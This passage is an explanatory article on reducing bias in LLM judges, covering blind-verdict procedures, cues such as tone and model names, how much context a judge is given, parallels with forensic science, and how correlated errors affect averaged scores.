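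3. The system locks the notes.
4. A fresh call reads the same material and the notes, and gives a blind verdict. The system stores this verdict where no later call can see it.
5. If the developer has held back relevant but potentially biasing context, another fresh call now receives it with everything from step 4 except the blind verdict. The judge may add notes but not delete any, and it must quote the passage that justifies each addition or correction.
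6. That call gives an informed verdict. If it differs from the blind verdict and no logged change explains why, the system keeps the blind verdict or asks a person to decide.

Step 4 hides the blind verdict because a provisional verdict can influence the final one. If there is nothing to withhold, the procedure ends there and takes two calls.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) adds a way to prove that a verdict was blind. Seven judges scored answers from three models, and the system published a hash of each score before it disclosed which model had written the answer. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and anyone can later check that the revealed score matches it. This makes it practically impossible to change a score unnoticed, but it doesn't improve the score itself. In this 58-question pilot, revealing the models' names made a negligible difference on factual questions but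 a significant one on geopolitically sensitive topics.

No published experiment appears to have tested the full procedure on LLM judges. The label tests in Proof-Before-Preference come fairly close, but those judges could see the labels while they wrote their notes. A direct test would need only four conditions, with the cue present or absent when the judge writes its notes, and present or absent when it gives its verdict. Comparing them would show how much of the bias enters at each step.

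### Cues inside the answer

A model's name or an earlier score is a removable cue, because removing it doesn't change the answer. Tone and length are inseparable cues, because they are part of the answer. Forensic science has inseparable cues too. Dror and colleagues point out that a handwriting expert can't examine a note without seeing what it says, which may bias the expert.

Some cues can still be inferred after the obvious markers are deleted. Removing the author's name doesn't help if the answer begins with "As I explained in my earlier draft". GPT-4.1's redactions failed in a similar way when a pronoun gave the person away. A developer can check for such leaks by asking another model to guess the cue from the redacted text. If it guesses better than chance, some trace of the cue remains.

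Rewriting every answer in the same neutral style would remove more framing cues, but the rewrite would replace the original and may drop a qualification or correct an error. It would also remove the tone that the evaluator needs to judge when tone is part of the task, as in a letter of condolence.

Controlling or measuring the cue is usually safer. Zarei and colleagues, for example, gave all summaries a fixed length relative to the article, which reduced the advantage of longer ones. Where that isn't possible, a developer can write pairs of answers with the same content but different tone or length, and count how often the judge's verdict changes. This test shows how large a difference between two scores has to be to be meaningful, though it doesn't remove the bias.

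### Context that the verdict needs

Withholding too much from the judge is also harmful. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gives the example of an assistant that looked up the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources didn't say. A judge given only this careful reply found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the sources, it found that one of them listed a price per square foot.

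On a benchmark of such source-based claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Acting on reports from a judge that lacks context can also make answers worse. When a model revised its answers using reports from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the share of instructions it followed fell from 84% to 70%. Telling it to revise without a report raised the share to 87%.

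The extra material has to be the right material. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. It is therefore useful to sort context by whether a correct verdict could depend on it. A correct verdict could depend on the source document and the user's constraints, but not on what happens to the model being judged.

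Forensic experts have also argued over what information examiners should see. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by William Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker matches, which can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. It uses the model to answer a persistent argument that background information makes examiners more accurate.

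Earlier reviews are the hardest case because they can contain both evidence and opinion. A judge can check a claim such as "The dose in paragraph two is wrong" against the source, so a system can pass it on as a question after the judge has written its own notes. A bare score of 2 out of 5 gives the judge nothing to check, but it may still be informative if it comes from a competent reviewer. In the experiment on earlier scores, the scores came from a random number generator.

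Code can use that information without showing it to the judge, by averaging the two scores. If each score has an error variance of σ² and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² (1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging two judges' scores halves the error variance if their errors are independent. If the second judge has seen the first score and their errors correlate at 0.6 as a result, averaging removes only a fifth of the variance.
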